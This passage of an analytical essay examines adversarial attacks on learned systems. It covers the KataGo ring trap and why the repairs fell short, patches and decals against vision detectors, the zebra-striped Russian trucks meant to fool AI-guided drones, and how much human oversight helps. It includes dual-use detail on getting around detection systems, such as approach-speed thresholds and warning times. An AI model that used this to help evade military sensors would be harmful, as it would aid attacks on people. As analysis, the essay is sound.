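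Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games against a version that did not look ahead. The researchers then added a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attack lost its next 1,000 games. The rule worked because the researchers knew exactly which behaviour to forbid.

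A second attack, trained against the patched program, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Even when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, enough to beat any human, the attack won 97 per cent of games. At ten million positions per move, it still won 72 per cent.

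The attacking program played Go badly and lost to human amateurs. People had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had found this weakness before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and beat it even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

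### Repairs that held only against the old attack

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08 per cent of the program's training games from positions in which the ring trap was under way. By the following May, the original attack won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo. After the attack was trained further, it won 47 per cent.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's continued training on trap positions. The second alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently. The table gives results for attacks trained or retrained against each version. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions, so rows with different amounts of search are not directly comparable.

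| Program attacked | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before repair | 4,096 | 97% | 14% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | not given |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | not given |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | not given |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
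| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | not given |

The repairs made the network harder to attack. The attack that won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version at 512 positions won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Each repaired version usually beat the attacks it had trained against, but most of the new attacks used variants of the same ring trap. People found these variants about equally easy to handle, while the network seemed to need to learn each one separately.

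These results concern programs from 2022 to 2024 and do not show how well current ones would resist attack, but more recent experiments on other problems have produced similar results. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on software that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the software cut the attack's success rate from 91 to 16 per cent, but a new attacker then found a different weak point.

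*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports an attack on AI players of the war game StarCraft II through agents that belonged to neither side. When the researchers retrained the victims, the training did not converge, and the victims got worse at ordinary games.

Training against a varied pool of opponents seems to help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies trained this way were harder to exploit than one that had trained alone. However, an opponent trained to beat them eventually won more than half its games against every policy tested. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) removed chosen moves from programs that had mostly learned poker. This did 2.2 times as much damage as removing moves at random in the simplest version of one poker game, and 4.8 times as much in the most complex version. Further training did not restore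 the programs' play.

### Patches, decals and disguised boats

Weapons mostly sense their surroundings with cameras and radars, which a Go program does not have. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied shore cameras that have to pick out drone boats among ordinary traffic. He tested 420 combinations of computer-designed hull patches. The patches stopped the software from detecting a boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but never made it label a hostile boat as a harmless one. If a radar were still tracking a boat that a patch had hidden from the camera, the mismatch would raise suspicion.

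Disguising the boat as a fishing boat is simpler and requires no knowledge of the software. Houthi forces in Yemen have used fishing boats to attack ships, sometimes with dummies as crew. Reifschneider's proposed defence combines the learned camera system with written rules. If the camera system classifies a boat as a pleasure boat, the defence checks whether it is approaching the port faster than pleasure boats normally do. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, this check flagged 94 to 95 per cent of the boats, while a check on speed alone flagged 12 per cent.

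An attacker who learned the approach-speed limit could stay below it, as in the radar-threshold cases, but would then need about 31 minutes to cover the last six nautical miles, compared with nine at 40 knots. A boat that turned towards the port late could still cut the warning time to about a minute. The two checks together also raised false alarms on 12 per cent of real pleasure boats, which could be a serious burden in a busy harbour.

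All of this testing was digital. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) also reports a physical test of printed decals meant to hide vehicles from software that analyses aerial images. In simulation, one decal had a net success rate of about 12 per cent. The physical test detected no effect, but it was too small to rule out a rate of up to 13 per cent, so it could not show whether the decal had failed. Shrestha and colleagues also found that much of the apparent success against object detectors came from simply having an object on the vehicle, whatever its pattern.

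*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a 100 per cent success rate in a physical test that used a projector. But the test had so few images that the researchers considered the usual accuracy measure unreliable. Neither experiment involved anyone trying to hit a moving vehicle.

### Striped trucks in Ukraine

At the end of May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks painted with bold white patterns. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, zebra stripes and swirling, leaf-like shapes. Russian bloggers said the paint was meant to confuse Ukrainian drones. One blogger mentioned the Hornet, a cheap American-made attack drone that Ukraine was using against supply trucks far behind the front.

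Two specialists told RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, why the paint might work. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy said that recognition software learns from labelled pictures to associate colours, patterns and textures with objects. If those pictures don't include the stripes, he said, the stripes would certainly affect the software's performance. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said that the paint makes the trucks unlike the pictures the software was trained on. He expected any one design to work only briefly, because Ukraine could retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The Russians could then change the design.

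RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might mean this cycle had begun. That is doubtful, because Newdick's article of 1 June already shows both designs. The Russians may have been trying several at once.

Ukrainian soldiers dismissed the idea. On 3 June Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said, "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as." UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) presents this as evidence that the trucks remain easy targets, but he was making a prediction. In July a Hornet crew member said in Okunev's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) that the crew welcomed the painting and hoped it would continue. Soldiers would have good reason to say this whether or not the paint worked.

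Neither side has published a measurement of how well the stripes work. A fair comparison would need the number of striped and plain trucks that passed within a drone's view, and the share of each that the drone detected. Counting burned trucks with stripes would not be enough, because that count would leave out any trucks the paint hid.

The effect also depends on how much of the targeting the software does. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed technology programme, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Okunev describes an operator who confirms a target and places a cursor on it, after which the Hornet guides itself to the vehicle. Anyone watching the video would probably notice a zebra-striped truck sooner than a green one, so the paint could help mainly while software is searching for targets no person has seen yet.

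Some drones also carry thermal cameras. In Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 report, the researcher Branka Marijan says the stripes would offer very little protection against a drone that relied mainly on heat. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to hunt for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

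The Russians had tried something similar in 2023, when they laid old tyres on the wings of parked bombers. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her remark supports the general principle, but she gave no figures either.

### Probes and practice copies

Armies have often discovered an opponent's habits from a few encounters, and a simple distance threshold takes only about six probes to find. The striped Russian trucks suggest that an attacker of learned systems might need even fewer. If the Russians reasoned that software trained on green trucks would struggle with striped ones, they could start painting without any probes. An army can try many such guesses with little effort.

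Finding the less obvious failures by live probing would be much harder. A learned policy has no single threshold to look for, and an observation in one situation may reveal little about the next. Gleave and colleagues needed 20 million time steps to train one attacker, which took around eight hours on a computer. An army collecting one observation a second from a live opponent would need about 231 days without a break to gather as many.

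Having a copy of an enemy's system to practise on therefore matters even more than it did in the past. The Americans learned a good deal from 20 runs with captured acoustic torpedoes, but an army with a working copy of a drone's software could run it millions of times without the drone's owner knowing. Newer search methods may reduce the effort further. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that doesn't need to train an opponent before it can find situations in which a policy fails.

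Capturing the machine may no longer be enough to copy its behaviour. The torpedo's steering was built into its circuits, so anyone who had the torpedo could reproduce its behaviour. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*, the Russians captured and dismantled a Hornet drone in spring 2026 but did not get the software that makes it work.

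An attacker who lacks the target software can practise on a similar system, with mixed results. Wang and colleagues' attack, trained only on KataGo, won just 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero, another strong Go program, and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. Their human expert did much better against Leela Zero because he understood the idea behind the attack and could adapt it. In Reifschneider's tests, patches worked less often when the attacker had less access to the camera software.

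Secrecy protects a system less if related systems are publicly available. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites an expert who said that Ukraine's military AI came from commercial companies, open-source projects and other available technology. An opponent could obtain some of the same technology.

### One flaw in every machine

Mass-produced weapons have always shared their flaws, as the German acoustic torpedoes did. The same is true of a fleet of drones that all run the same neural network, so the historical lesson applies directly to them. An enemy who discovers one flaw can weaken the whole force.

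The crews of earlier weapons, however, differed in skill and temperament in a way that copies of the same software do not, so adding drones can give less protection than adding crews did. Suppose each drone fails to recognise one truck in ten. If three drones fail independently, only one truck in 1,000 gets past all of them. If they share the same flaw and have the same view of the truck, one in ten gets past all three.

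Real drones would fall between these extremes, because they approach from different angles and in different light. Separately developed programs may also share a flaw. People have used the ring trap against several Go programs besides KataGo. Tseng and colleagues found the same weakness in their vision transformer, and suspect that self-play training causes it.

Variety still offers some protection. An attack on the 2022 version of KataGo worked against one earlier version but not against a much earlier one. Shrestha and colleagues' decals also affected some image models much more than others. An army could mix several versions of its software to keep one trick from defeating them all, though some of its drones would then use a less capable version. Attackers can also test against several versions, as *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) does by trying its camouflage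 patterns on four generations of the same family of detectors.

### The speed and side effects of retraining

Changes in tactics and software have usually spread faster than new equipment, and learned systems should benefit from this. North Vietnam's MiG-21 pilots stopped flying for about three months to retrain after Operation Bolo. Once an air force had a corrected network that worked, it could in principle load it into every drone in a day.

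Producing that network is the slow part. KataGo needed about five months of training before it reliably beat the first ring attack, although its developer was not under wartime pressure and used very few trap positions. An army that had photographed only a few striped trucks would not have the thousands of pictures that Humphreys estimates it would need. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) explores a possible way round this, using AI-edited pictures to prepare software for camouflage, with a test set of 303 real photographs of camouflaged vehicles. If such methods work well, a new paint scheme might protect trucks for days instead of weeks.

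Retraining a learned system to fix one weakness can impair skills that seem unrelated. Countermeasures in earlier wars also had side effects, but a captain who towed a noisemaker knew how it limited his ship and could decide when to accept those limits.

Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the fallen blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87 per cent to about 10, but the runner could no longer deal with normal blockers. When they trained the runner against both normal and fallen blockers, the normal one won 57 per cent of the time, up from 48. In a new attack, the blocker defeated both retrained runners by lying down and tripping them. In the quantum computing experiment, the repair lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points.

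For a weapon, even a small loss of accuracy can be dangerous. Marijan warns that software trained too heavily on stripes might react to a logo on a civilian vehicle or a pattern on a building. Similarly, De Cubber says that an army wants its software to recognise military buses without classing school buses as military. A retrained network therefore needs to be tested again, which takes up some of the time that a software update saves.

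An officer can correct a crew's mistake with a brief instruction, and the crew will normally remember how to do the rest of its job. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily teach novice Go players to defend against the ring trap. KataGo, however, still lost to variants of the trap after more than a year of training on such positions.

### Crews who notice the bait

The experiments give a good reason to keep people involved. Most people would spot a truck under zebra stripes, and a Go player who knew about the ring trap would recognise it. A frozen network cannot learn from its losses, even after losing to the same trick 50 times. People can also become suspicious for reasons nobody wrote into their orders, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983.

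But trained people were deceived in most of the historical cases, including the North Vietnamese controllers in 1967 and the Syrian missile crews in 1982. People also miss things when nobody is trying to deceive them. Reifschneider cites an experiment with simulated security cameras in which two-thirds of operators missed a conspicuous event, and experienced staff did no better than beginners.

Having a person approve each strike protects better against wrongly marked targets than against missed ones. The operator can refuse to attack a school bus that the software marks as a target, but if the software fails to mark a striped truck, the operator may have nothing to approve. An operator who watches the whole video can still find the truck, but RFE/RL reports that the Hornet's design could allow one person to supervise several drones at once. The more drones that person supervises, the more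 the search depends on the software.

UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) says that people were still flying battlefield drones remotely in July 2026, but expects AI to take over more of the work as drones multiply.

### From the laboratory to combat

Game experiments are good evidence that a system can perform extremely well on average and still have a serious weakness. KataGo is a particularly strong example because it played better than any human, and a person could repeat the attack against it. One such system is enough to disprove the idea that great skill guarantees robustness.

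These experiments are much weaker evidence about how often such attacks will matter in war. The attackers could lose millions of times without consequence, and their victims could not change tactics, call for help or refuse to play. After losing several drones to the same trick, an army could ground the rest or return to manual control. The rules of Go are fixed and both players see the whole board, whereas a weapon may have poor visibility or damaged sensors, but may also have several ways to check a target. Some of these differences would make an attack harder, and others would make it easier.

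A win rate also measures something different from military success. The person who exploited KataGo had to set up one trap per game and could take his time, whereas a decoy has to work at a particular place and moment, often alongside other operations, as in the Bekaa Valley. A trick that worked 86 per cent of the time might have been of little use there if the attacker could not choose when it worked.

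Camera experiments are closer to combat but still leave out much of it. Reifschneider used recorded tracks from ships' transponders instead of radar data and simulated the attacks, because real recordings are scarce. His pictures of drone boats came from the internet and included only 300 labelled craft. The tests can compare defences under the same conditions, but the detection rates might be quite different in a real harbour.

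The record from Ukraine has nearly the opposite problem. The drones, trucks and operators are real, but nobody outside the armed forces knows which software version a drone carried, what it detected or when a person took over. For example, footage that appeared in January 2024 shows a Russian Lancet drone locking on to an armoured vehicle, then swerving at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War treats this as a fault in the drone's automatic targeting, but the video alone cannot show what in the scene caused it, or whether another Lancet would make the same error in the same scene.
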